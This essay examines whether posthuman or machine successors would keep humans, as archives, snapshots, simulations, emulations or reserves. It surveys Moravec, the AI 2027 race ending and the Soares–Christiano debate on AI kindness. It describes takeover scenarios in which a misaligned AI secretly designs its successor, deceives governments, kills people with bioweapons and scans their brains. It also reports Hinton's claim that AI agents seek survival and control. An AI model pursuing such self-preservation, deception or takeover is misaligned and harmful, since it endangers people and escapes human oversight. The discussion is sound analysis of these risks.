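# Whether posthuman or machine successors would preserve human beings

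## What it would mean to be kept, and where the idea comes from

Many writers on the long-term future expect that unmodified humans will eventually stop holding power. Their successor, meaning whatever holds power after them, could be humans who have enhanced themselves, computer models of human brains, or machines. Most recent writing is about machines, particularly superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Its developers might fail to give it the goals they intended, which would make it misaligned. People in the field call it a takeover if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power.

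Discussions of takeover usually focus on whether humanity survives, but that question has more than two answers if a successor can store genomes, scan brains and run people as software. Retention means a successor's keeping human beings or information about them in any form, from a file to a living population. Whether a successor would make the effort, and whether the people concerned should want it to, depends a good deal on what it keeps.

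### Five forms of retention

The least demanding form is an archive of cultural and genetic records, such as books, films, languages, medical files and genomes. An archive contains information about people but no one who has experiences, so nothing that happens to it can hurt or please anyone inside, and the keeper alone decides what to read, copy or delete. A keeper with human genomes and the right equipment could grow new humans, though they would be different people from those the genomes came from, just as identical twins are different people from each other. A keeper with enough letters, recordings and DNA from one individual might also try to build a model of that person from these indirect traces, without a brain scan. *You Only Live Twice*, a paper on bringing back the dead by computer, calls this "indirect digital immortality".

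A snapshot is a stored record of one person's brain at one moment. It would have to capture whatever physical detail carries that person's memories and character. A snapshot has no experiences on its own, so if the person woke after a thousand years in storage, it would seem to them that no time had passed. It differs from a very detailed medical file because the person might be revived, meaning restored to conscious life, in a body or as software. Whoever holds the snapshot decides whether to do this, and can ignore any instructions the person left or never act at all.

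Suppose instead that the keeper runs its stored people now and then, perhaps to check a historical hypothesis, predict how humans would react to something, or simply watch. It would need snapshots or reconstructions of them, plus enough of a simulated world to put them in. If a program can have experiences, which philosophers dispute, then these people have them while it runs. The keeper picks the scene, edits it and switches it off when it has what it wanted. An ancestor simulation does this on a large scale, with descendants or successors simulating past people and their world. The people inside need not know that they are in a simulation.

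An emulation is a running computer model of a particular brain, meant to think and behave as that person would. In the fourth form of retention, emulations go on with their lives, remembering yesterday and planning for next year. Their stored state keeps changing, so the original snapshot soon becomes an out-of-date backup. If programs can be conscious, these people have experiences as continuous as anyone's. Unlike a snapshot, they also make choices. But whoever controls the hardware can slow, copy or stop them. How much say they have in this depends on law and property in a world the successor runs.

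Last, a successor could leave living humans in a reserve, keeping a breeding population and somewhere for it to live. We would not need a theory of consciousness to establish that the residents have experiences. They would run their daily lives, perhaps very comfortably, while the successor set the reserve's boundaries, decided how long it lasted, and possibly controlled the size of the population. Both a zoo and a rich, self-governing country under a distant protector would count as reserves.

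The options in this list run roughly from less to more, but they also differ in who benefits. A reserve can preserve humanity for a million years without preserving anyone now alive, since its residents die and their children replace them. The same goes for an archive of genomes. Snapshots and emulations preserve particular people, or something very like them, and might do so after the species has gone. Someone who hopes for "human survival" could mean the survival of the species or of particular people, and a successor could easily preserve one without the other.

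A keeper that holds good snapshots can start emulations from them whenever it likes, but it can turn an ordinary archive into a snapshot only by reconstruction, which means filling the gaps with guesses. So a successor that is unsure whether it will ever want humans back has some reason to scan them while they exist, since it can delete a scan later but cannot scan a brain that is gone. It might want them back out of curiosity or affection, or to trade the copies for something. Some authors include acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict how the other would act.

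### Resurrection as a duty, and as physics

In the oldest of the modern schemes, the nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov taught that the living have a duty to resurrect all the dead by scientific means. His scheme did not involve machines displacing people. The blogger romanplusplus, who is sympathetic to the project, compares it with space travel, which also began as an outrageous ambition and became applied engineering. By his account, though, people mostly forgot Fedorov's idea until it was rediscovered by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Because Fedorov thought resurrection was owed to the dead, the living had a reason to carry it out however little use the dead might be to them. Later versions largely leave out that reason.

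Frank Tipler, an American physicist, argued that if the universe ends by collapsing, the amount of computation possible in its last moments could grow without limit. The intelligence that existed then, at what he called the Omega Point, could use that computation to bring back the dead. As *You Only Live Twice* summarises his argument, this intelligence could reconstruct all possible people. Nobody would need to have saved any information about the dead, because they must be somewhere among all possible people. But the real Isaac Newton would come back alongside many people almost identical to him, with nothing to mark him out. The scheme also requires the universe to collapse, and astronomers have found since the late 1990s that its expansion is speeding up.

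### Moravec's machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was early to combine the idea of machine successors with resurrection. He described several versions, and his writings together include all five forms of retention.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) wrote of the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake humans in every area, and proposed transferring human minds into machines as the way to keep up. His book *Mind Children*, published two years later, describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from it. Moravec looked forward to this future, but he thought ordinary death wasteful because so much of what a mind has worked to acquire is lost with it. The press has quoted the book as claiming that our artificial offspring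 could remember "almost everything about us".

Moravec based the dates in his forecasts on an estimate of the retina's processing power. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he counted about a million output fibres from the human retina, each delivering some ten results a second. A computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and reached ten trillion for the whole brain. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over two decades and a personal computer to do so in about four. The scaling factor is a guess between two numbers a hundredfold apart,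 and the estimate covers only processing power, not how anyone would write the software or read it out of a living brain.

He proposed reading out the mind through surgery. A robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with sensors on the exposed brain of a conscious patient and scans the top few millimetres. It writes a program that models that layer and checks the program's signals against those of the tissue. The patient has a button that swaps the simulation in and out, and presses it until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue underneath and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the patient wakes in a new body, with no break in their train of thought. The surgeon works this slowly so that there is no moment at which the patient seems to die.

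Moravec observed that once a mind is a program, one can copy it to tape. If an accident destroys the machine, someone can read the tape into a blank computer, "resulting in another you minus your experiences since the copy". This snapshot is attractive largely because the patient in *After Life* holds the tape as insurance, but the technology doesn't require the patient to be the one who holds it.

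Moravec did not expect such people to stay as they were. They would speed themselves up, put off boredom, trade memories with one another and take on other people's skills, until each individual was a temporary mixture of fragments. He wanted to include animals too, because living things have accumulated a great deal of useful information over billions of years, and humanity's descendants could use it. Whales and elephants would contribute thoughts and motivations, and simpler organisms little more than their DNA, stored in data banks. But a successor that keeps minds for their useful information doesn't need to keep them whole, and the descendants Moravec described would keep them as fragments.

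All this helps only those alive when the surgeon is available. *Mind Children* also proposed reconstructing people already dead, in a passage that the journal The New Atlantis quotes at length and then attacks. Archaeologists already infer a good deal about historical figures from documents, pottery fragments and X-rays of mummies. Moravec thought that superintelligent archaeologists, with instruments able to measure buried objects atom by atom, should be able to extend this work until they recover long-dead people "in near-perfect detail" at any stage of their lives.

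The New Atlantis makes two complaints of unequal merit. One is that the evidence is far too thin to reconstruct a dead person. Abraham Lincoln is one of the best-documented people of his century, yet historians keep writing new biographies of him because the known facts support many readings. A simulated Newton would be a caricature, and there would be almost no evidence from which to simulate his mother. This complaint seems right, because many different inner lives fit the same surviving traces, and greater intelligence does not help when the evidence that would decide between them is gone. Moravec would have to reply that the evidence is still there, hidden at the scale of atoms, but he gives no reason to think that a thought in 1680 left any such mark.

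The other complaint is that feeling, creativity and the private side of a person are "not reducible to data" of any kind, so even a record of every synapse would not help. This is a claim about what minds are, and the lack of detail in old letters and film clips is not evidence for it. A reader can therefore accept the first complaint without accepting this one. It may well be hopeless to reconstruct a person from scraps but only difficult to take a snapshot of a living one.

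*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes preserving a living human population. Moravec thought that machines could do every essential job after about 2050. Because they work well in space, they and their industry could move out to the wider solar system, leaving the Earth to the humans who stayed, as a "nature preserve subsidized from space". He added that human biological heritage would be safe "in libraries at least", though it would matter much less. The only protection he gives the reserve is that the machines would have a better place to go.

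A year later, Moravec wrote less about the humans on Earth and more about computing power in space. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) supposed that intelligent machines would eventually convert matter into computers as efficiently as physics allows. He estimated that encoding a human brain would take under 10¹⁵ bits, and a human with a body and immediate surroundings 10¹⁸. A city of a million people would then take 10²⁴ bits. At 100 atoms per bit, the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could hold 10³⁰ such cities.

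Having room to exist would not guarantee human minds running as software a living. In this essay minds pay for memory and processing time by selling what they produce, and human minds do badly because they have to simulate a body and need all data presented as something they can see or touch. Moravec compares the human to somebody in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. A few might make a living from human-flavoured art. The others would be under pressure to economise by dropping the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that deal with it, and then to buy replacements for their inner mental processes from the AIs, until what was left was no longer human in any sense. So the fourth form of retention, people living on as emulations, is unstable in his own account even though nobody evicts them.

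The remaining way for humans to be kept is in memory. Moravec's superminds are roughly as far above humans as humans are above bacteria, but people occasionally think about bacteria, even about a particular one under a microscope. A supermind might similarly recall some human event, and with enough effort it would recall the event so exactly that the person remembered would be alive inside the memory. The recall might be accurate or "artistically enhanced", depending on what the supermind wanted. Such minds would be so powerful that they could replay all of human history many times, with variations, using an infinitesimal share of their attention. Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost certainly one of these replays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his better-known argument about ancestor simulations eleven years later.

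Moravec's calculation works only if the share of attention is above zero and goes to simulating people in full. His only support for either assumption is the comparison with bacteria, which also gives reason to doubt them. Microbiologists examine very few individual bacteria, they do so for their own purposes, and none has tried to bring a dead bacterium back to life.

The remark people remember comes from *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's (1995) profile of Moravec for *Wired*. In Moravec's scenario, robots do every job better than people by 2040, and taxes on robot-run companies support everyone from birth. Then one of these companies goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The machines there compete, evolve and use up the local materials, and eventually they want the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, though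 he expected the end to be swift and painless. The nature preserve of 1991 does not appear in this version. He put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more.

Moravec did not regard this as a disaster. He expected the machines to take an interest in their origins, as people do in the origins of life. With so much computing power, he thought, they could trace atomic events backward and rebuild the whole of human society, and it would take them very little effort to "preserve us this way". When Platt called the outcome humanity's demise, Moravec replied that the robots were a continuation of humanity, like any new generation of children, and that in the long run they were "much more likely to resurrect us" than people's biological children were.

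The comparison may be true, but it sets a low bar, because people's biological children are very unlikely to resurrect them. The method is also doubtful. Running physics backward requires a nearly complete record of the present, and part of that record left the Earth long ago as light, which no machine can overtake. *Resurrection through simulation*, a later forum post, suggests starting a simulation at some point in Earth's history, running it forward, and forcing it to agree with all the surviving evidence. This avoids the need to catch the light, but it only produces a history consistent with the evidence. There may be a vast number of such histories, most of them full of people who never lived, and the uncertainty grows the further back one goes.

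### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Moravec's machines preserve people out of historical interest after a more or less gentle succession. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same technology being used after a mass killing, which makes it a useful example for the arguments about motive, cost and identity. Published in April 2025, it is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable AIs. In the "race" ending, one of two, OpenBrain keeps going despite signs that its system Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 secretly designs its replacement, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the US government's trust, and later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that harms humans. The two AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the two governments believe is a peace settlement.

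By 2030 the robot economy has filled the special zones that governments set aside for it, and humans are in the way. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival".

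By 2035 nobody in the story has revived anyone. A memory bank holds human genomes and brain scans alongside those of other animals and plants. These are the first two forms of retention, records and snapshots, and their keeper also killed the humans. The story mentions no promise, and nobody outside is left to hold the keeper to one. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues add a footnote to the sentence about scanning: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The joke depends on whether a person whose brain has been scanned has died, and the repeated "arguably" suggests that the writers are unsure.

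Something human-shaped does live on in the remade Earth's bioengineered creatures, which are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like surroundings all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. They exist because Agent-4's training left it with a jumble of drives that include doing impressive research and pleasing whoever evaluates it. Creatures that always approve satisfy some of those drives more reliably than people would. It would be a stretch to call this a reserve, since no existing human lives there and the successor has kept only a few human features that it happened to like, bred into something else. This part of the story is a reason for caution about the comforting thought that an AI trained on human approval will always want humans around.

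A scenario of this kind can show that an outcome is coherent, because a reader can check whether any of the steps from an ordinary software company to a memory bank full of the dead contradict each other. This one shows that extermination and retention are compatible, since a successor could kill nearly everyone and still keep detailed copies of them. It can also raise questions that get missed in more abstract discussion, such as who would own the scans.

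*AI 2027* cannot show how likely this outcome is. It aims at predictive accuracy, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and points to separate research on timelines, computing power, security and the goals AIs might have. But it also calls its task impossible, describes the story as one of many possible futures, and says that uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, well before any of the events just described. Each added detail also makes a story less probable. The brain scans are especially weakly supported because nothing else in the plot, including the takeover, depends on them. Even if the rest of the story is plausible, the memory bank needs a separate argument about what such a machine would want. Another footnote leaves room for a different answer, calling it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care to some extent about the well-being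 and preferences of humans.

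## Arguments about whether a successor would want to keep us

Writers have proposed several motives that a successor like the one in *AI 2027* might have for keeping people. Some depend on people being useful to the successor, for instance as something to study, while others depend on it caring about them. Any such motive would lead the successor to keep people only if they satisfied it better than anything else it could make from the same matter. If a computer file would satisfy the motive just as well, the successor would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

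*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI wholly indifferent to humans could still use the energy in living things, and that if it enclosed the Sun to collect its output, the Earth would freeze. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people, because a species that has built one superintelligence might build a rival. Soares compares humans with horses, whose numbers fell after the invention of the car and which still exist because some people like having them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that sparing humanity would take so few of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference either way would decide the matter. They disagree about how likely such a preference is, but both think the outcome depends on it.

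### Curiosity

The argument from curiosity runs roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence will want to learn as much as it can.
2. Human beings are so complex that no model of them can be perfect.
3. So it can go on learning about them only while there are real ones to observe.
4. Therefore it will not destroy them.

Tom Dekan argues this way in *AI Needs Us?*, and most of his essay supports the second premise. He starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data has no description shorter than itself, and Dekan suggests that a human life may not have one either. That would limit how far a successor could compress a person, so it would need more storage. But it would not prevent the successor from copying a person, just as a file of random digits can be copied even though it can't be compressed.

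Dekan also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. Humans may well be such systems, but an emulation would also run them step by step, so irreducibility supports running people but doesn't establish whether they need bodies.

His best evidence is a calculation from chaos theory by the physicist Michael Berry about balls on a billiard table. Predicting the ninth collision requires including the gravitational pull of a person standing nearby, and predicting the 56th requires including every elementary particle in the universe. If people are similarly sensitive to small influences, an emulation would soon drift away from what the original would have done. A successor that wants to know what these particular people will do next therefore has to keep them. But if it killed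 them, there would be no future behavior to predict. For a successor that only wants to know how humans behave in general, chaos is a smaller obstacle. Weather forecasters cope with it by running many slightly different simulations, and the successor could do the same with emulations.

Dekan adds, following the novelist Iain M. Banks, that simulations this detailed might be conscious, in which case switching them off would be killing. This worry would deter only a successor that already minded killing people, and the curiosity argument was supposed to work without that assumption.

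One commenter replied to Dekan that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible ought to turn humans into computers. Dekan answered that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects, and that humanity is more complex than pi. The commenter responded that humanity, like rocks and planets, is a product of chance. An AI that wanted something complex to study could build it, the commenter argued, and something built to be interesting would be more interesting than anything that arose by chance.

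Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute Soares now heads, make a similar argument on the website for their book against building superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they doubt that a superintelligence would be curious at all. Chess programs win without feeling any drive to win, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world without fascination. Even if it were drawn to interesting things, it would have more interesting uses for the matter and energy that humans take up. It might build other minds to study or interact with, but for almost any set of values the most fascinating possible minds would not be human. If something like humans did turn out to be the most fascinating thing possible, Soares and Yudkowsky expect the result would be horrible, presumably because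 an experimenter with no concern for its subjects would do to them whatever taught it most.

Whether an AI would feel curious matters less than it may seem, because it can want information as a means to something else. The objection that matter has better uses is harder to answer. The best reply is that nobody designed humans, which cannot be true of any purpose-built mind. Humans are therefore evidence of how evolution produces intelligence, and a successor that expects to meet aliens might want such evidence. A mind that it designed itself would mostly reflect its own assumptions. This gives the successor a reason to study us, but each further observation would add less than the one before, and at some point it would learn more by using the same resources elsewhere.

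The number of people the successor would need also matters. A survey of a few thousand people can estimate an average for billions nearly as accurately as for a city, because the error depends mostly on the sample size. Dekan objects to such statistical shortcuts because rare events and outliers can change how a complex system behaves. This is a reasonable objection, but it supports scanning everyone while they exist rather than keeping them alive, since the scans would include the outliers. One of his commenters suggested using living people, on thousands of real planets, each with a human population and a false sky. A successor that distrusted its simulations might do this. For most purposes, though, curiosity is a reason to keep scans of everyone, occasionally emulate some of them, and keep at most a small living sample.

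*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AIs, makes a more cautious argument. An AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal later, so it should avoid doing things now that it cannot undo. Resurrecting humanity and its ecosystem might take more resources than sparing them, and resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust whoever had killed them. The point about irreversibility is sound, but a good set of scans and genomes would preserve much of the option to bring humans back. The point about trust does favour living humans over scans, but only if the successor expects to want their trust and would not simply edit the memory of being killed out of the copies.

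### Interest in its own history

Moravec expected machines to take an interest in their origins. If a successor values its own past, it has a reason to preserve humans, because they made it and are part of that past.

On the same page about fascination, Yudkowsky and Soares call it very unlikely that an AI would keep humans alive because it cared about preserving its history. Their more important objection is that caring about history might not lead it to help us. Perhaps the AI "preserves our brains in amber", or stores a record of how our atoms were arranged. They cannot rule out that it would keep such records, or even run emulations "in a controlled setting every once in a while", but they regard most of these endings as unhappy. The least implausible way they can think of for people to live on is that the AI sells its records to distant aliens, which they don't consider a happy ending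 either.

In one respect, this motive is a stronger reason to keep us than curiosity. A successor that wants interesting minds could replace us with more interesting ones, but one that values us as its makers could not find a substitute, just as a museum cannot replace a Roman coin with a better one struck last week. So the objection that other arrangements of matter would suit the successor better has little force here. The remaining objection is that the history it values is already past. Living people have children and change their habits, and after ten thousand years a human population would be a poor guide to the people who built the first AIs. A successor that wanted an accurate record might prefer that people not change.

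One could reply that a witness can answer questions the maker of a record didn't think to ask. That is a good reason to keep snapshots detailed enough to run, and to wake someone when a question arises, but it doesn't give the person who is woken any claim to a life afterwards.

### Gratitude and filial love

Moravec also called the machines humanity's children. People who find this picture comforting seem to reason that children usually love their parents, and that AIs, as our children in the sense that matters, will therefore love us or at least feel they owe us something.

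The second premise is the weak one. Human children love the adults who raised them, biological parents or not, because evolution equipped them to do so over a long and helpless childhood. Without that evolved capacity, being made by someone does not produce love. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument about filial love as about fascination. They think a superintelligence would probably lack it, and that if it had a similar drive, humans would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. The argument from gratitude is weaker still, because people are normally grateful for benefits that someone meant them to have. Companies build AIs to sell, and retrain or retire the ones that disappoint. An AI that had learned human ideas about gratitude could find reasons in this for resentment.

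A defender can still say that AIs learn from a lot of human writing, in which duties to parents come up constantly, and that they might adopt some of that sense of duty. Christiano makes a similar argument in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, but without relying on family feeling. He thinks there are many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about the civilisation that created it and has interacted with it, and he knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that rules them all out.

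If a successor did feel gratitude, it would want to keep the particular people who had helped it, whereas a curious successor might need only a representative sample. The grateful successor might decide that its helpers were a few thousand engineers, or everyone whose writing it had learned from, and that it owed nothing in particular to the rest.

### A small amount of kindness

The longest argument about motives concerns kindness. It began in the comments on another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), which he wrote partly to show that he isn't prejudiced in favour of humans. He would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the universe and enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. But he expects AIs to leave the universe bleak, and he uses two parables to explain why he thinks people miss this.

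In one of them, humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen, who politely explain that they would like to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses but find them too powerful. The humans ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. "No," the drones reply, "that's a you thing." In the other, engineers reassure each other that their AI will have complex values. The AI escapes, burns the biosphere for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" perform dances that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex, because no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them. The puppets otherwise resemble the office creatures of *AI 2027*.

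Soares concludes that wanting every kind of mind to get what it wants is a human value, even though it is generous toward others, and that neither sentience nor complexity will give a machine this value. He and Yudkowsky later restated the point on the book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, saying that they have broad cosmopolitan values and do not think AIs will fulfil them.

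Christiano accepted that such values do not arise automatically. In the comments on the post, he disputed the narrower claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would just kill them all. By kindness he means respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist, and he has in mind an amount too small to justify any real sacrifice. He argues that humans have some of this kindness, since people care a little about what powerless creatures want, apart from liking the look of them. Humans are also the only smart minds anyone has observed, and they were not chosen as an example for their kindness. A mind with messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and there is little selection pressure against a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy. Developers also train AIs to imitate humans and reward them for seeming kind. Christiano infers that nobody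 should be confident an AI will have no kindness at all, though he still thinks a takeover could easily kill billions.

Yudkowsky argues, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness resulted from a string of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours without being clever enough to keep exact accounts, lived among allies, understood other people by empathy, and came to believe in religions and moral truths. On this view, aliens might have a 5 percent chance of following a similar route to kindness, and AIs practically none. Christiano disagreed, arguing that if ten separate accidents each added a little kindness, other minds probably have ten accidents of their own, and the total should vary less between kinds of mind than if kindness had a single cause.

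This works if the causes add up. If they multiply, so that empathy does nothing without a life among allies, one missing cause can bring the total to zero, and Yudkowsky's pessimism makes more sense. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano has shown whether the causes add or multiply. Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly while they were not very bright, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap will eventually stop being kind.

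#### Whether a weak preference would reach existing people

Even if Christiano is right that an AI would care slightly about humans, Yudkowsky and Soares have a further objection, which they set out most fully in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They argue that an AI's preferences are not independent of each other, so its other preferences would distort a weak one about humans. For example, people who want to preserve nature would still, given the power, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and do something about larvae that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would likewise want to change some things about them.

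This problem is worse when the AI's preference about humans is weak. Suppose the AI scores each way of using some matter, *x*, as *w* × *h*(*x*) + *g*(*x*), where *h* measures how well *x* satisfies its preference about humans, *w* is the small weight it gives that preference, and *g* covers its other preferences. Even if existing people have the highest possible *h*, an edited version with a slightly lower *h* scores higher whenever the gain in *g* exceeds *w* times the loss in *h*. If *w* is one in a billion, almost any gain in *g* is enough. The AI ends up with something that counts as human by its own standards and suits its other preferences better than we do. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares wrote that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but that he would still count replacing humanity with an "optimized" facsimile as killing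 us.

The preference could also lead to a bad outcome even if nothing distorts it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It could grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wishes for the destruction of humanity. It could hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could decide that all animals count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it could put scanned brains into a simulated world and leave them alone, where the first to master the simulation becomes dictator until the stars burn out. They use these examples to argue that there are many ways to care a little about people, and that very few of them lead to a wonderful future.

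Christiano instead measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. On this view, a small preference resembles a small fund that the kind part of the agent controls, and the agent's other preferences don't affect how it is spent. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that partly humanlike values would work like a full set of human values with a low weight. Much of the dispute depends on whether a small preference works like a protected fund or like one term in a sum. Nobody knows how to tell these apart in present AIs, and a real mind might contain neither.

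Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He wrote that he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same five dollars could help them ascend and learn the meaning of friendship. Christiano replied that most people who try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing try something else, and that they can ask it what it wants. He said ordinary respect for what others want includes letting them run their own lives, and he didn't think an AI would need a perfect theory of human preferences to avoid murdering anybody.

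Soares answered that the creatures might not object. They might agree to each step and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. That is a real danger, but quite different from extermination, as Soares acknowledged. By the end of the exchange, he had moved somewhat toward expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred.

The essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, points out that a utilitarian who maximised happiness would also have reason to replace existing people with something that used their atoms more efficiently. Ordinary niceness doesn't supply that reason, because it is partly about leaving others alone. The distortion argument is strong against any preference for a certain kind of thing to exist, since an AI can always look for a better instance of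 that kind. It is much weaker if training has taught the AI to treat people's refusal as a reason to stop.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, argued that even this sort of respect would break down once a mind thought about it hard enough. Concepts like "existing" and "preferences" might seem confused to a superintelligence, and its kindness might come to apply to an idealised human that no actual human resembles. Another commenter objected that an AI with any kindness would foresee this result, find it horrifying and avoid it. Habryka replied that he expected the process to horrify him, but that it need not horrify the AI.

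Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness shouldn't also have a trace of human cruelty, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies or the exercise of power. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He was disputing that an AI would be indifferent to humans, and he saw indifference as only one of the ways a takeover could kill us. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* he thought the most likely way was war between AIs, since an AI that paused to protect humans might lose to one that didn't. A slight motive to preserve humans could therefore be real and still have no effect during the takeover.

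Another participant in the same discussion hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without chickens. This was meant to show that humans are less kind than Christiano believes, but it is compatible with his definition of kindness, which covers only creatures that already exist. An AI with the same attitude might let everyone now alive finish their lives in comfort and then let the species end. Of the motives discussed so far, kindness gives the best reason to expect that a successor would leave living people alone, but it may give no reason to expect future generations.

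### Built-in care

Developers could try to make an AI kind rather than hope it becomes kind by accident. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, proposed this in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Fortune (2025), he told the audience that any smart AI agent would quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reported his view that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient would not work. Hinton knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, so he wanted developers to give AIs something like maternal instincts. He said that an AI that did not parent him would replace him, according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*.

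Superintelligent AI mothers would presumably be able to remove their maternal instinct, but Hinton said, in a remark quoted in a SaskToday column, that "most of them won't want to" because they don't want us to die. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. One that wants babies to live can see that a version of itself without that wish would let them die. But an AI would want to keep a slightly faulty instinct for the same reason. If developers installed one that responds to helplessness in general, or to being needed, the AI might prefer charges that are more helpless than we are.

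The comparison with mothers is imperfect because a baby controls its mother only in a few matters, mainly food and sleep, and has no say in where the family lives. Most mothers also want their babies to grow up, but humanity could grow up in the relevant sense only by becoming something like a superintelligence, which an AI might not allow. Soares nevertheless agrees with Hinton on the main point. He wrote that an AI would not kill humans if it cared about them and enjoyed having them around more than any puppets it could build from their atoms. He called getting an AI to care in this way a big alignment problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Hinton's proposal, at least as these outlets reported it, does not explain how to make an AI care.

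If developers did give a successor a mother's care for people, the result would be better for living people than anything the arguments from curiosity or history support, because a mother would not accept a scan of her baby as a substitute. But a mother also makes most of her baby's decisions, so a whole species under that kind of care would be living in a reserve.

### Successors who remember being human

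Successors descended from humans, such as emulated or enhanced people, would have gratitude and filial love as ordinary motives, at least at first, without anyone having to install them. They would remember their parents, and some might have parents still living. These feelings are poor guides to what a machine would do.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out in *The Age of Em* (2016) what a society of emulations, which he calls ems, might look like. Employers would copy the most productive ems over and over, until most ems descended from perhaps a thousand people or fewer. Running an em would cost roughly in proportion to its speed, so an em that had finished its work could retire to a much slower speed at little expense, and an archived copy would need only storage. Ems would routinely be preserved, because they would want this for themselves. Unmodified humans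 would live away from the em cities as retirees, on income from what they owned when the change came. In Hanson's account, their protection depends on shared institutions rather than affection. Ems would use the same courts and financial institutions as humans, and could not easily seize human property without endangering their own.

Even so, his scenario is less reassuring than shared memories might suggest. Most people would never have been scanned, and the archives would hold mainly those whom someone had found worth copying. Competition pushes em wages down toward the cost of running an em, which leaves little to spend on sentiment. A typical em in the book also runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so in two calendar years it has about two thousand subjective years in which to forget its relatives. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two by human clocks before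 something else replaced it, and he doesn't claim to know what its replacement would do.

Nick Bostrom considered descendants further off in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He asked what fraction of all people with experiences like ours live in ancestor simulations. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, meaning that they have acquired most of the technology that physics allows. Let *i* be the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history, the simulated fraction is

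*p* × *i* × *N* / (*p* × *i* × *N* + 1).

Suppose that one civilisation in ten survives (*p*), one survivor in a thousand is interested in simulating people like us (*i*), and each interested one runs a million simulations (*N*). Then *p* × *i* × *N* is 100, and about 99 percent of people like us are simulated. Because *N* could be enormous, Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true, though he did not claim to know which: almost no civilisation survives long enough to run such simulations, almost none of those that do are interested in running them, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

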